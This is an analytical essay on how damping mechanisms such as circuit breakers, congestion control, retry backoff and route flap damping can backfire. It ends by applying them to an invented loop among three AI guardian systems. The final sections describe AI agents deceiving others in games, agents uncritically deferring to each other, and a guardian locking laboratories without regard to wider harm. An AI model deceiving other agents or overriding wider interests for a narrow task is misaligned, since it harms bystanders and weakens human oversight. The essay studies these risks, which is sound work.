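*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compares a mathematical model of a market with and without a circuit breaker. In the model, the breaker makes the price more likely to reach the threshold that triggers a halt, even without panic. Some investors are more optimistic than others and borrow money to hold more shares. They would be unable to sell during a halt, and a further fall in value might leave them unable to repay, so they reduce their holdings before the halt begins. More pessimistic investors buy the shares, but only at a lower price. Near the threshold, small pieces of bad news therefore move the price more than usual, and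 volatility and trading rise sharply.

As a hypothetical example of how much this could matter, suppose the index is one percentage point above the trigger with an hour of trading left, and its typical move in an hour (the standard deviation) is 0.8 points. If the moves are random, the chance of hitting the trigger in that hour is about 21 per cent. If fear of the halt raises the typical move to 1.2 points, the chance rises to about 40 per cent.

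Chen and colleagues report that market data support the model's predictions. Any such test is difficult because prices are usually volatile on a day when the index has already fallen by 6 per cent, whether or not a breaker exists. The magnet effect predicts a surge of trading near the threshold, but ordinary fear could produce much of it. The model avoids this problem by simulating the same day with and without a breaker, but it relies on assumptions about how investors behave.

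A breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall, according to a longer abstract of the paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), so the model also doesn't imply that exchanges should abolish breakers. A breaker does harm when investors are trading to share risk, because it blocks useful trades, such as those of a pension fund that needs to reduce its exposure. When investors are speculating irrationally, it can help by blocking trades they would regret.

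China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of January 2016. It stopped trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, fell 5 per cent, and for the rest of the day if the index fell 7 per cent. The index hit both limits on 4 January, the first trading day of the year, and again on 7 January, when the market was open for less than half an hour in total. Regulators suspended the system that evening.

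After each 15-minute halt, the index needed to fall only about two more percentage points for the market to close for the day, so anyone who wanted to sell had good reason to do it immediately. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise prices, delayed their adjustment to new information, and contributed to volatility and speculation. It notes that individual investors dominate the Chinese market, so big institutions might have reacted differently.

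Chinese rules also barred any single share from rising or falling by more than 10 per cent in a day. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined shares that hit the upper limit while the market collapsed. By one measure, the pull of that limit was six times as strong when the index was close to triggering the market-wide halt. Buyers, too, were apparently hurrying to trade while they could. The sample is small, but the result suggests that two safeguards can strengthen each other's side effects.

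The breaker did not cause the whole decline. Investors were already worried about the Chinese currency and about the approaching end of a ban on share sales by large shareholders. Prices rose on 8 January, the first day without the breaker, but the index fell about 5 per cent on the next trading day and continued to decline that month. At most, the episode supports the conclusion that the breaker made the falls on two days faster.

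### Pauses in single shares

Market-wide halts are too rare for good statistics, but pauses in single shares are common. Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How effective are trading pauses?*, used Nasdaq order records to study the pauses that US exchanges introduced after the flash crash. They compared what happened after a pause with what happened after similar price moves before the rules existed. This is better than comparing bad days with good ones, although markets may have changed in other ways between the two periods.

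They found that traders' orders during the pause helped the market find a price that better reflected the available information. The draft, Hautsch and Horvath (2017), adds that pauses tend to break a local trend and that traders who supply liquidity use the time to revise their positions. However, pauses did not cool the market down, since prices afterwards were more volatile and liquidity was lower than they would otherwise have been. Traders also behaved differently when they expected a pause, so the rule had an effect even on days without one.

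These findings are fairly encouraging if the aim is to protect investors from trading at absurd prices, but not if it is to damp a disturbance, because a system that is more volatile after a safeguard has acted may soon trigger it again.

Evidence from Japan is more favourable. Pauses there seem to improve trading in single shares, especially those that trade infrequently, because they attract new buyers and sellers and give people time to reconsider the price. They help much less with volatile shares that have already been falling, particularly when the whole market is in decline. A comparison of two European trading venues likewise found that pauses worked less well when the cause affected the entire market. This makes sense if pauses work by attracting new traders, because most people who might otherwise step in have losses of their own when the whole market is falling.

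### Linked prices that stop separately

On 24 August 2015, after heavy falls in Asia and Europe, the Dow dropped by almost 1,100 points within minutes of the opening. The S&P 500 did not fall far enough to trigger a market-wide halt, but exchanges paused trading in single securities 1,278 times that day, in 471 different shares and funds. Many of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares and themselves trade like a share.

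Normally arbitrage keeps a fund's price close to the value of its holdings. But before buying a fund that looks too cheap, arbitrageurs need to know what the shares it holds are worth and be able to sell them. Suppose a fund holds ten companies in equal amounts. Seven are trading 5 per cent below yesterday's price, and trading in the other three is paused. If those three might reopen anywhere between 5 and 25 per cent down, the fund's loss could be anything from 5 to 11 per cent. A careful trader will offer to buy the fund only at 11 per cent below yesterday's price, and may offer even less because the trader can't sell the three paused shares to offset the risk. That low offer may push the fund's price to the limit of its own band, which would pause trading in the fund too.

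One large fund of dividend-paying companies fell as much as 35 per cent, although the shares it held fell far less. Each pause protected traders from dealing in one security at a doubtful price, but it also removed information they needed to price others. The price bands also hindered the recovery, because a fund that had fallen much too low could hit its upper band as it returned to a sensible price, which halted trading in it again.

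The way trading restarted made this worse. Reopening auctions could set a price only within fixed limits called collars. If the price that would have balanced the orders was outside the collars, many orders went unfilled. Those traders kept buying or selling once normal trading resumed, and the fund's price soon reached another band. Trading in hundreds of securities stopped more than once.

Exchanges have since changed their auctions. NYSE now widens the collars on two of its electronic exchanges if the orders do not balance within them, and tries again five minutes later. Other exchanges don't resume trading in a share until the exchange that lists it has reopened it or new price bands are available. The exchanges also proposed amending the LULD Plan to give nearly all exchange-traded funds the same narrow bands as large companies' shares. The bands for funds tied to a single company would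 instead follow those of that company's share.

Halting shares and the futures and options based on them together avoids some of these problems, and several countries do it. When Thailand's main index fell by 8 per cent on 4 March 2026, the exchange halted all three at the same minute (MGR Online, 2026). But no exchange can halt trading abroad. American funds that hold Korean shares can keep trading while the Korean market is halted, according to UA.News' *South Korea halts trading after KOSPI falls more than 8%* (2026), and their prices may drift away from the value of those shares. This can be inconvenient, but the funds' prices may also be the only evidence of what the halted shares are worth.

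Guardian AIs that relied on one another's readings would be in a similar position to the funds. If one paused, the others would lose its readings and might have to assume the worst about whatever it had been monitoring.

### Where to set the limit

South Korea has become a test of how a fixed limit works in a much more volatile market. Its exchange halts trading for 20 minutes if the KOSPI, the main share index, is down by at least 8 per cent for one minute. This had happened only six times before 2026. The halt on 7 July was the sixth of that year, as India Infoline's *Kospi Plunges Over 8%, Triggers Circuit Breaker* (2026) reported, and another on 29 July was the eighth, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). Another followed on 15 October.

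A change in the market explains this better than the idea that the halts don't work or even cause the falls. *Preying on Leveraged ETFs* (2026) reports that the KOSPI's annual volatility rose from 19.5 to 86.1 per cent between the periods it compares. The paper attributes part of the increase to funds that promise a multiple of a single share's daily return. The shares it studies include two that make up about half the Korean market.

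Such a fund has to trade in the same direction as the market. Suppose investors put $100 million into a fund that promises twice a share's daily return, so it holds a position worth $200 million. If the share falls by 10 per cent, the position is worth $180 million and the investors' money has shrunk to $80 million. To offer twice the return again the next day, the fund needs a position of only $160 million, so it must sell $20 million of the shares. After a rise, it must buy. This is the same kind of positive feedback as portfolio insurance. A halt at midday does not reduce it, because the amount the fund must sell depends on the whole day's fall.

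After this change, ordinary trading could trigger the same limit, which was meant for emergencies. At a volatility of 19.5 per cent, a typical daily move is about 1.2 per cent, so a fall of 8 per cent is more than six times the typical size. At 86.1 per cent, a typical move is about 5.4 per cent, and the same fall is only one and a half times that. If daily returns followed a bell curve, falls that large would then occur about once every 14 trading days.

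Raising the limit would make halts rarer but would let larger falls through. Wang and Saxena measured this trade-off for the automatic freeze in their simulated market of AI traders. With the limit set at a price move of three standard deviations, the freeze needlessly stopped 400 DeepSeek traders an average of 0.6 times per calm hour. Raising the limit to five reduced this to 0.2. With 400 Gemini traders, which move prices more because they buy after falls, the same change still left 1.5 needless stops an hour, down from 2.4. A limit chosen for one model could therefore be wrong if the traders switched to another.

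*Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds, in a mathematical model, that a halt triggered by high volatility has a weaker magnet effect than one triggered at a set price. Traders can try to trade before the price reaches a known limit. A volatility limit is harder to anticipate because prices can reach it while moving in either direction. The idea remains theoretical, and traders with good data might learn to predict that limit too. The European comparison found that keeping thresholds secret made no difference, possibly because traders could estimate them from past pauses.

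Korea also has a milder safeguard, called a sidecar, that applies only to trading by computer programs. If futures on the KOSPI 200 index fall by 5 per cent or more for at least a minute, the exchange suspends program trading in shares for five minutes. This is meant to interrupt the loop between machines while leaving people free to buy.

The sidecar has not prevented larger falls. On 7 July 2026 it took effect at 10:23 a.m., and the whole market halted at 1:51 p.m. The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) reported that it was triggered on 23 November for the second session in a row. Investors were selling because they were worried about the AI industry, and pausing program trading for five minutes would not have changed their minds. The sidecar might still have softened the falls, but these two days don't show whether it did.

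### How long to stop, and how to start again

A short pause may end before anyone has checked the facts, while a long one traps people who need to sell, which gives them more reason to sell before trading stops. In the European comparison, shorter pauses and narrower price ranges worked better, but that result covered only single shares on markets with many traders. The five-second pause of 2010 may have been long enough for futures traders, but it would have been far too short for the firms that had stopped trading shares.

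Under the newest American rules, trading instead restarts when enough buyers are likely to be present. Nasdaq and NYSE Arca were due to begin overnight trading on 6 December 2026 and stay open 23 hours a day during the working week, according to The National Law Review's *23/5 Trading Begins Sunday* (2026). Few people trade at night, and an SEC staff analysis cited in Mondaq's *23x5 Trading Comes To US Exchanges* (2026) put existing overnight trading at about 0.9 per cent of all share volume, though it was growing quickly.

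The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) therefore sets wide, fixed price bands for the night. The lower band is 20 per cent below the closing price or the last trade at 7:45 p.m., whichever is lower, and the upper band is 20 per cent above whichever is higher. If a share closes at $50 and is trading at $46 by 7:45, it can trade overnight between $36.80 and $60. Trading does not pause automatically when the price reaches a band. The listing exchange may halt the share, but the halt then lasts for the rest of the night session, so that trading resumes when more buyers and sellers are available. The exchanges describe the rules as temporary and plan to revise them once they have data from overnight trading.

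Exchanges also differ in what they let traders do during a halt. In Korea, traders can cancel orders but not enter new ones until a ten-minute auction begins. On the NYSE, they can do both while trading is stopped, which gives buyers longer to respond but may also allow sell orders to pile up. If the auction for an NYSE-listed share does not balance electronically, a specialist called a designated market maker can run it by hand, even if this takes longer than the 15 minutes.

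After a market-wide halt in the United States, futures on the Dow, the Nasdaq-100 and the Russell 2000 reopen first, ten minutes after the halt began, according to CME Group's *U.S.-Based Equity Index Futures Price Limits*. Shares can't reopen for at least another five minutes. In the meantime, traders can see what others are willing to pay for the market as a whole before they commit to prices for thousands of separate companies. This staggered restart requires exchanges with different owners to agree on the order in advance. In Thailand in March 2026, the exchange also asked its members to keep their trading programs switched off from the restart until the end of the day, so people did most of the trading when the market reopened.

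## What other damping mechanisms are there, and when do they backfire?

A trading halt works because an exchange can stop everyone on it at once. The internet, power grids and company networks have many owners and no central authority that can do this, so engineers mostly rely on rules that each machine follows by itself. Nearly all of these rules have backfired in some cases.

### Lowering the response

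The simplest mechanism is a rate limit, which caps how much a machine may send or do. The hospital's software in the opening example had one, but it made the loop worse because the laboratory's software responded to delays by repeating its requests. A rate limit damps a loop only if the other side responds by requesting less.

The early internet had the laboratory's problem on a large scale. A computer sends a file in packets, and the recipient acknowledges each one. If an acknowledgement doesn't arrive in time, the sender transmits the packet again. Jacobson and Karels (1988) report in *Congestion Avoidance and Control* that in October 1986 the data rate between two sites in Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. They traced much of the trouble to the senders' timers. When the network was busy, acknowledgements arrived late, so senders repeated packets that were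 only delayed, and the copies slowed the network further. The timer in the official specification could cope with loads of at most 30 per cent of capacity.

Better timers prevented most of the needless copies. Jacobson and Karels also changed how much each computer sends, using a policy they borrowed from the computer scientist Raj Jain. Each sender has a window, the number of packets it may have in transit at once. The sender adds one packet to the window after each round trip without a loss and halves the window when a packet goes missing.

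Senders have to cut their traffic sharply because a congested network carries leftover traffic into the next moment, where it adds to the new traffic. Queues then grow by a constant factor, and senders must reduce their traffic at least as fast. Jacobson and Karels warn that if senders also increased their traffic by a constant factor when the network is clear, it would "oscillate wildly". Senders would inevitably overshoot the network's capacity, causing congestion that builds quickly and clears slowly.

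The same rule also helps senders share a line evenly. Suppose two senders share a line with room for 100 packets, and their windows are 80 and 20 when it overflows. Both halve, to 40 and 10. Each then adds one packet per round trip, so the line is full again after 25 trips, with windows of 65 and 35. After the next cycle they are 57.5 and 42.5. The gap between the windows halves each cycle, although neither sender has any information about the other. If both had grown by 10 per cent per trip instead, the first window would have stayed four times as large as the second indefinitely.

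No central controller has to count or direct the senders, because each one can detect its own missing packets. Jacobson and Karels tested this with four transfers that shared one slow link. Under the old rules, about 4,000 of 11,000 packets were repeats, and one transfer got almost no bandwidth. The new rules reduced repeats to 89 of 8,281 packets, and the senders used the link's full capacity. The method is still in use, according to ESnet's *Unjamming the Information Superhighway and saving the Internet*.

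Slowing down when packets are lost has weaknesses, though. Even in the successful test, two transfers ran almost twice as fast as the other two, partly because their recipients used different software. A sender that never halves its window can take the capacity that others give up, so Jacobson and Karels wanted network equipment to discard most of that sender's packets. Packet loss can also be misleading, because a packet lost to electrical damage looks like one lost to congestion. They calculated that losing 1 per cent of packets this way would cut the data rate on a typical path by 14 per cent. Later designs therefore also use rising delays as a signal, an approach that Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet* traces to a 1994 paper.

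Slowing down only delays a file transfer, but a defence that halves its activity under strain protects less, possibly during an attack that an enemy designed to cause the strain.

A cap on authority limits the damage an escalation loop can do without changing the loop itself. For example, security software might be allowed to isolate at most 5 per cent of a hospital's computers without approval. But ten programs with the same cap could together isolate half of them. And if an attack had reached a third of the computers, a single program would reach its cap long before it contained the attack.

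### Spreading out the moment of action

Some overloads occur only because many clients act at the same time. Suppose a server that can accept 100 connections a second fails briefly and drops 1,000 clients. Each client tries again exactly ten seconds later. The server accepts 100 and rejects 900, which all try again ten seconds later. The last clients reconnect after 100 seconds, even though the server is idle for nine seconds out of every ten.

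If each client instead waits a random time between zero and 20 seconds, the average wait before trying is still ten seconds, but only about 50 clients arrive each second. The server can accept them all, so every client is back within 20 seconds.

Random waits before retrying work only if the range is wide enough. With waits of up to five seconds, about 200 clients would arrive each second and roughly half would fail. Clients rarely know how many others are waiting, so programmers usually have them double the range after each failure. The 500 or so rejected clients would then retry over ten seconds, which the server could handle. Jacobson and Karels argue that when the number of senders is unknown and constantly changing, waits must grow at least exponentially to be reliable.

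Doubling the wait between retries without randomizing it can be worse than not doubling it. If all 1,000 clients waited 10 seconds, then 20, then 40, and so on, they would still arrive together each time. The last 100 would get in on the tenth attempt, almost three hours after the failure.

Google Cloud's outage on 12 June 2025 was partly of this kind. A faulty update crashed the software that checks customers' requests. Engineers found the cause quickly, but in one large region the many copies of the program restarted together and overloaded the database they all needed. According to Google's incident report, the program lacked randomised exponential backoff. That region took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover, much longer than most others.

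Power engineers have had to spread out disconnections rather than retries. German rules from the mid-2000s required small solar plants' inverters, which connect the panels to the grid, to disconnect immediately if the grid's frequency rose above 50.2 hertz. High frequency means that generators are producing too much power, so the rule made sense when solar panels were rare. By 2011 there were so many that on a sunny day the rule could have removed far more generation than the 3,000 megawatts continental Europe kept in reserve for sudden losses, turning a small surplus into a severe shortage within a second.

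In 2012 Germany ordered changes to about 315,000 existing solar plants to fix what became known as the 50.2 hertz problem. Newer inverters reduce their output gradually as frequency rises, and many older ones were set to disconnect at different frequencies. If 10,000 MW of solar power were divided equally among 13 disconnection frequencies, evenly spaced from 50.3 to 51.5 hertz, each step would remove about 770 MW. The first few steps would probably end the surplus, and the remaining plants would stay connected.

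Staggered limits do not always help. The ten units in the earlier cascade example had ten different limits, yet most single failures still brought them all down. When each withdrawal adds to the strain on the remaining units, staggering can only slow the collapse. It is useful when each withdrawal reduces that strain, as with solar plants, where each disconnection lowers the frequency.

### Overloads that outlast their cause

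Damping may come too late, because some overloads continue after their cause has gone. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) named this pattern in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*. A surge or a fault starts the overload, and a feedback loop then sustains it.

*Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. A server answers three requests per round. For each waiting request above four, a sender gives up and sends a copy, up to three copies per round. The copies join the queue two rounds after the delay that caused them. The table shows the queue after a single burst of nine or ten requests, with no new requests afterwards.

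| Round | Waiting after a burst of 9 | Waiting after a burst of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 10 |
| 1 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 2 | 7 |
| 6 | 0 | 7 |

The smaller burst causes only a brief delay, but adding one request to it causes a permanent failure. The server then works at full capacity forever, answering three requests per round while three more copies arrive.

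Returning the load to normal is often not enough to end such a failure. Charapko (2024) describes a hypothetical service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 750. Once it is caught in a loop of retries, it recovers only after operators reduce the ordinary load below about 500, so they must turn away about a third of the usual requests even though the original problem is over.

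Amazon's cloud service failed in a similar way on 20 October 2025. A software fault made one of its databases unreachable, and engineers restored access in under three hours. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers then tried to re-register a huge number of them at once. The attempts took so long that they expired and went back into the queue, and the system made no progress until engineers restricted new work and restarted parts of it. This recovery took about three more hours.

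Later that morning, another protective routine caused trouble. Amazon's load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, test each server and remove any that fail. Some new servers did not yet have their network settings, so they alternately failed and passed the tests, and the load balancers kept removing and restoring them. Engineers stopped this by turning off automatic removal. Amazon then announced a limit on how much capacity a load balancer could remove because of failed tests.

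Such failures seem to be uncommon but serious. Huang (2022) describes a search of more than 600 public incident reports that found 21 such failures, most commonly lasting four to ten hours. Companies choose which incidents to publish, so these figures can't show how often the failures occur. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, stress that standard safeguards, including retries, stop the vast majority of failures. Removing retries altogether would be a mistake, because they let requests succeed after brief faults and do harm only when many accumulate.

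Brooker (2021) welcomed the work of Bronson and colleagues but thought it overstated its novelty, because control engineers and health care researchers already knew such problems well. The work's advice that investigators treat the sustaining loop as the root cause, rather than the event that started it, is still useful. If an operator fixes only the trigger, another trigger can start the same loop.

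Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, locate the fault in how components are combined. Each component reacts to a shock by trying to stabilise itself, which destabilises another. In their simulation, a server can handle 35 requests per step and clients send 30, retrying after every four steps without an answer. After a long enough surge, the server spends its time answering repeats of requests it has already answered. Exponential backoff ends this but makes clients wait. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prefer to have the server keep first-time requests in a separate queue and answer them first, which can remove the failure without the delay. The server then needs a reliable way to recognise repeats, which is harder if the senders are run by strangers or enemies.

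### Holding a decision steady

Amazon's load balancers were flipping between two states. Hysteresis prevents this by using different thresholds for switching on and off. A thermostat set to exactly 20 degrees could turn the heating on and off every few seconds, but one that turns it on at 19 and off at 21 will go longer between changes. A minimum holding time also limits flipping, by blocking another change until a set period has passed.

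Either method delays the return to normal. Hysteresis also means that the current reading alone no longer determines what a machine is doing. At 20 degrees, one thermostat may be heating while an identical one is not, depending on earlier temperatures. An outsider trying to predict a defence would need to know its history as well as its rules.

Machines may return too early without a suitable holding time. When a fault split the European grid into three parts on 4 November 2006, the north-eastern part had too much generation. Many wind turbines disconnected, which helped, but they reconnected automatically while operators were still trying to reduce output.

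### How route flap damping prolonged outages

The best-documented case of damping that backfired comes from internet routing, and it combined hysteresis with a holding time. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks. Each one announces routes to its neighbours, listing which blocks of addresses it can reach and through which other networks, and withdraws a route if the connection fails. A faulty line can make a route "flap", or repeatedly disappear and return.

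In the early 1990s, every flap created work for every core router on the internet. The load sometimes crashed routers, which could set off a cycle of crashes. Engineers therefore developed route flap damping in 1993. Each router keeps a penalty score for each route from each neighbour. With the default settings on Cisco's routers, a withdrawal adds 1,000 points, a change of path adds 500, and the score halves every 15 minutes. The router ignores a route when its score exceeds 2,000 and accepts it again only when the score falls below 750. A route that disappears three times at two-minute intervals is suppressed for about 28 minutes.

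Route flap damping was meant to suppress routes that failed repeatedly. But *Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* (Mao, Govindan and colleagues, 2002) showed that it could suppress a route for up to an hour after a single failure, because of the way networks normally search for an alternative path.

In their example, networks 1 to 5 are all connected to one another, but only network 1 links directly to some destination. Network X can reach the destination only through network 5. When network 1 withdraws its route, network 5 still has an old route through network 2, so it announces that one. That path also depends on network 1 and soon disappears, so network 5 announces a longer one through 2 and 3, then one through 3, 4 and 2, and finally withdraws the route. X has received three changes of path and one withdrawal, which add up to nearly 2,500 points. If network 1's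 link now returns, X will ignore the working route for about 25 minutes.

Every router followed its rule correctly. But the score counted changes, which occur both when a route is unstable and when the network is settling down after a single failure, so the damping penalized recovery as if it were further disturbance.

Mao and colleagues confirmed the effect on real Cisco and Juniper routers in a small test network. They also simulated a realistic piece of the internet 50 times. With damping, routes took an average of 243 seconds to settle after they returned, although suppression occurred in only 11 runs. Without damping, they took under two seconds. Another safeguard makes a router wait 30 seconds between announcements about the same route. Shortening this wait to five seconds, an apparent improvement, made damping more harmful. The average rose to 558 seconds because the routers announced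 more of the useless paths and collected more penalties.

The dampers also affected one another. Pei, Massey and Zhang (2005) found that damping worked as intended only if a route flapped persistently. Routers suppressed and released the same route at different times, and each release sent new messages that could add to the penalties at other routers. In their simulations, the mistaken suppression that Mao and colleagues had discovered caused only about 30 per cent of the delay after a single flap.

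Network operators had tried to fix the problem by agreeing on common settings, including a rule not to suppress a route before its fourth flap. The example above produces four flaps, so the rule would still allow suppression. In May 2006 RIPE, the forum for European network operators, published *RIPE Routing Working Group Recommendations On Route-flap Damping* (Smith and Panigl, 2006), which advised against damping. It reported that one withdrawal had produced 41 events a few networks away, and concluded that "the cure has become worse than the disease". Routers had also become powerful enough to cope with the flapping.

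Mao and colleagues proposed a fix for route flap damping. After a failure, a network tries its paths from best to worst, so each new path is less attractive than the last. Their version ignores a run of changes in one direction and counts only reversals. It eliminated false suppressions in their simulations, and needed at most eight extra messages to detect a route that really was flapping. Neither router makers nor operators had adopted it by 2006.

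Damping returned with a simpler change, a higher limit for suppressing routes. *RIPE Routing Working Group Recommendations on Route Flap Damping* (Bush, Pelsser and colleagues, 2013) reported measurements in which 3 per cent of address blocks caused 36 per cent of all route updates. A limit of 2,000 points removed 47 per cent of the updates but suppressed 14 per cent of address blocks at some time. Raising the limit to 6,000 cut the share of blocks suppressed to 2.1 per cent, but removed only 19 per cent of the updates. The paper recommended a limit of at least 6,000, which suppresses the blocks that cause the most updates and lets through many of the rest.

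Some networks kept the old settings despite both recommendations. In *BGP Beacons, Network Tomography, and Bayesian Computation to Locate Route Flap Damping*, Gray, Mosig and colleagues (2020) sent out test routes that flapped on purpose and inferred which networks suppressed them. At least 9 per cent of the networks they measured used damping, mostly with the equipment makers' outdated defaults. Bush and colleagues had considered a new default, but worried that it would surprise operators who relied on the existing one. Finding a fault in a damping rule and publishing a correction may not be enough to remove the rule once it is running in equipment with thousands of owners.

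### Asking a person

A person can notice what a score leaves out, such as a route's recovery. Human confirmation also adds delay. As in the earlier models, this delay slows mutual alarm but can widen the swings if corrections already arrive late.

The number of decisions also limits human review. Suppose an officer needs three minutes to check an alert and software raises 100 an hour. The officer can check 20, so after an hour 80 are waiting and the newest will wait four hours. The officer will probably start approving alerts unread. Even with few alerts, people may simply accept the computer's output, as the Patriot crew did in 2003.

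Hotlines between operators address a different weakness, which is that each side knows too little about the other. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US government needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, and the two countries set up a direct line the next year. A hotline can clear up a misunderstanding, but only if people at both ends have time to act on the call.

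At 3:01 a.m. on 28 September 2003, a tree caused a line carrying power from Switzerland to Italy to fail, which overloaded a second line. Swiss operators had about 15 minutes to relieve it. At 3:11 they telephoned their Italian counterparts and asked them to import less, and the Italians did so within ten minutes. Calling was the right step, but the request came late and the reduction was too small. The second line failed at 3:25, the remaining links to Italy disconnected within seconds, and almost the whole country lost power.

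If no person can react quickly enough, a simple machine can take over instead. Belter and Głąbowski describe the Simplex architecture, which pairs an advanced controller with a simpler one that takes control if the first behaves unsafely. This limits what a single system can do, but it does not ensure that several simple controllers taking over during the same crisis will be compatible with one another.

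### The methods compared

| Method | What it counters | Cost | Known failure or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Escalation | Delays legitimate requests | Feeds the loop if others respond by asking again |
| Cap on authority | Damage from any runaway loop | Weaker response to a large real threat | Caps on separate systems add up |
| Slow increase, sharp cut | Overload among strangers | Some capacity stays unused | Mistakes damage for congestion; rule-breakers gain |
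| Randomised waiting with backoff | Simultaneous retries | Some clients wait longer | Doubling without randomness keeps clients in step |
| Staggered limits | Simultaneous disconnection | Changes to existing equipment | Does not stop a cascade if each withdrawal burdens the rest |
| First-time requests before repeats | Overload that outlasts its trigger | Needs a way to recognise repeats | Hard to apply to senders who disguise repeats |
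| Hysteresis and holding times | Flipping | Slow return to normal | Route flap damping suppressed working routes |
| Human confirmation | Fast escalation, misread signals | Minutes or hours of delay | Queues grow; people approve without checking |
| Hotlines | Misunderstanding between operators | Staff must be available on both sides | The call before Italy's 2003 blackout came too late |

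## How could a set of separate AI guardians be kept from running away together?

The damping methods that would suit guardian AIs depend on how the guardians affect one another, which is easiest to judge by tracing one loop step by step. The scenario below and all its numbers are invented.

### A loop through three guardians

Three agencies each run one guardian. The network guardian prevents attacks on vital computer networks, and it can quarantine a segment (one part of a network) by blocking its traffic. The laboratory guardian monitors sensors in laboratories to detect anyone making a dangerous pathogen. It can lock lab equipment, and it reports suspects to the payments guardian, which can freeze their accounts.

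One morning, a faulty update makes the traffic on eight segments look hostile, and the network guardian quarantines them. Each segment carries sensor readings from two laboratories, so the laboratory guardian loses contact with 16 laboratories. Its designers expected anyone making a weapon to disable the sensors first, so it treats ten minutes of silence as a sign of concealment, locks the laboratories' equipment and reports the 16 organisations that run them. The payments guardian freezes those organisations' accounts. Suppliers' billing programs then retry the failed payments many times a minute. On 12 segments that had been normal, the flood of retries looks like an attack on the banks. The network guardian quarantines those segments too, which starts a second round.

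| Step | Round 1 | Round 2 | Where damping could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network guardian quarantines segments | 8 | 12 | Let sensor readings through the quarantine |
| Laboratory guardian treats silent laboratories as hiding something | 16 | 24 | Check for a quarantine before assuming concealment |
| Payments guardian freezes organisations' accounts | 16 | 24 | Delay large payments instead of freezing everything |
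| Retried payments make new segments look hostile | 12 | 18 | Tell the network guardian about each freeze |

Each quarantined segment silences two laboratories, each silent laboratory leads to one freeze, and each freeze makes an average of 0.75 new segments look hostile. The loop gain is therefore 2 × 1 × 0.75 = 1.5. In the tenth round, the network guardian would quarantine about 300 segments. To its operators, this would look like an attack that kept spreading despite the quarantines.

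Weakening a single link can end the escalation. If the payments guardian froze only half the accounts, the gain would fall to 0.75 and the loop would die out, though only after about 32 quarantines, four times the original eight. If the laboratory guardian instead checked for quarantines and so dismissed nine out of ten silent laboratories, the gain would be 0.15 and there would be about nine quarantines in total.

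Each of these measures has a drawback. If the quarantine lets sensor readings through, an attacker could use the same gap, and news of a freeze could leak to real criminals. Checking for quarantines is the most effective measure in this example, but someone could first provoke a quarantine to hide work on a pathogen. The laboratory guardian would then need another source of evidence, such as a separate sensor line or an inspector at the door.

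No two of these guardians form a feedback loop by themselves. For example, the network guardian affects the laboratory guardian, but the laboratory guardian affects it in return only when the payments guardian is also running. Testing guardians in pairs can miss feedback that occurs in larger groups, and in this case it would detect none.

### Would capable guardians foresee the loop?

AI systems capable enough to guard against catastrophes might work out that they were reacting to one another. Anthropic's newer models reached truces, which supports this possibility. In the scenario, one message from the network guardian explaining its quarantine could prevent most of the damage.

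But the guardians would have reasons not to share everything with each other. If the network guardian disclosed which traffic patterns trigger a quarantine and that information leaked, attackers would learn how to avoid one. Hammond and colleagues warn that private information can cause failures even between agents with the same goal.

A guardian would also have to decide whether to believe a message. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which AI agents played a game of hidden identities. The deceivers won 70 per cent of the time, although the game is roughly balanced for skilled human players. In another study the paper cites, adding one persuasive adversary to a debate among agents lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. A guardian could often check a message against its own sensors, but in this scenario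 the laboratory guardian has lost its sensors.

More capable agents may also be too ready to accept one another's conclusions. In *Position*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) had four agents with different roles assess invented credit applications in turn, and each could read the earlier agents' reasoning. Groups of small models agreed about 90 per cent of the time and corrected 20 per cent of errors, while groups of large models agreed more than 99.9 per cent of the time and corrected almost none. A payments guardian that deferred like this would freeze every account on the laboratory guardian's list.

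This evidence is limited. Every agent in a group was a copy of the same model, so some of the agreement may reflect identical judgement rather than deference. The models were also much less capable than today's best, and some of the paper's figures on a related effect are inconsistent. In Anthropic's test with scattered facts, the most capable model did far better than the others, which is evidence against the paper's finding.

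The guardians also need time to foresee a loop, and the ten-minute wait before the laboratory guardian assumes concealment lets them share what they know. If its designers shortened the wait to catch weapon-makers sooner, and a full round took 15 seconds, the tenth round would begin just over two minutes after the first. The guardians might still stop the loop in that time, but their human supervisors probably could not.

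Even a guardian that predicted the whole sequence might have no reason to hold back. Suppose the laboratory guardian's designers count a missed pathogen as a loss of 1,000 and locking the 16 laboratories as a loss of 2. If it estimates a 1 per cent chance that the silence hides a weapon, waiting has an expected loss of 10, so it locks them. Predicting the frozen accounts and the second round of quarantines would not change that decision, because harm to banks and networks is not part of its task. Its designers could count that harm too, but they would then have to decide how much disruption to hospitals and businesses is worth a given reduction in pandemic risk, and narrow tasks were attractive partly because they avoided such judgements.

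The guardians could instead commit to not acting on one another's side effects. This helps only if each guardian can rely on the others to keep the commitment in an emergency. Hammond and colleagues list the difficulty of making credible commitments as a separate risk factor, and they also warn about rigid and mistaken commitments. If the guardians always kept this one, an attacker could disguise an attack as a side effect.

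Greater capability would therefore probably prevent many innocent misunderstandings, but it is less likely to help when each guardian's own task gives it a good reason to continue.

### What a coordinator could and could not do

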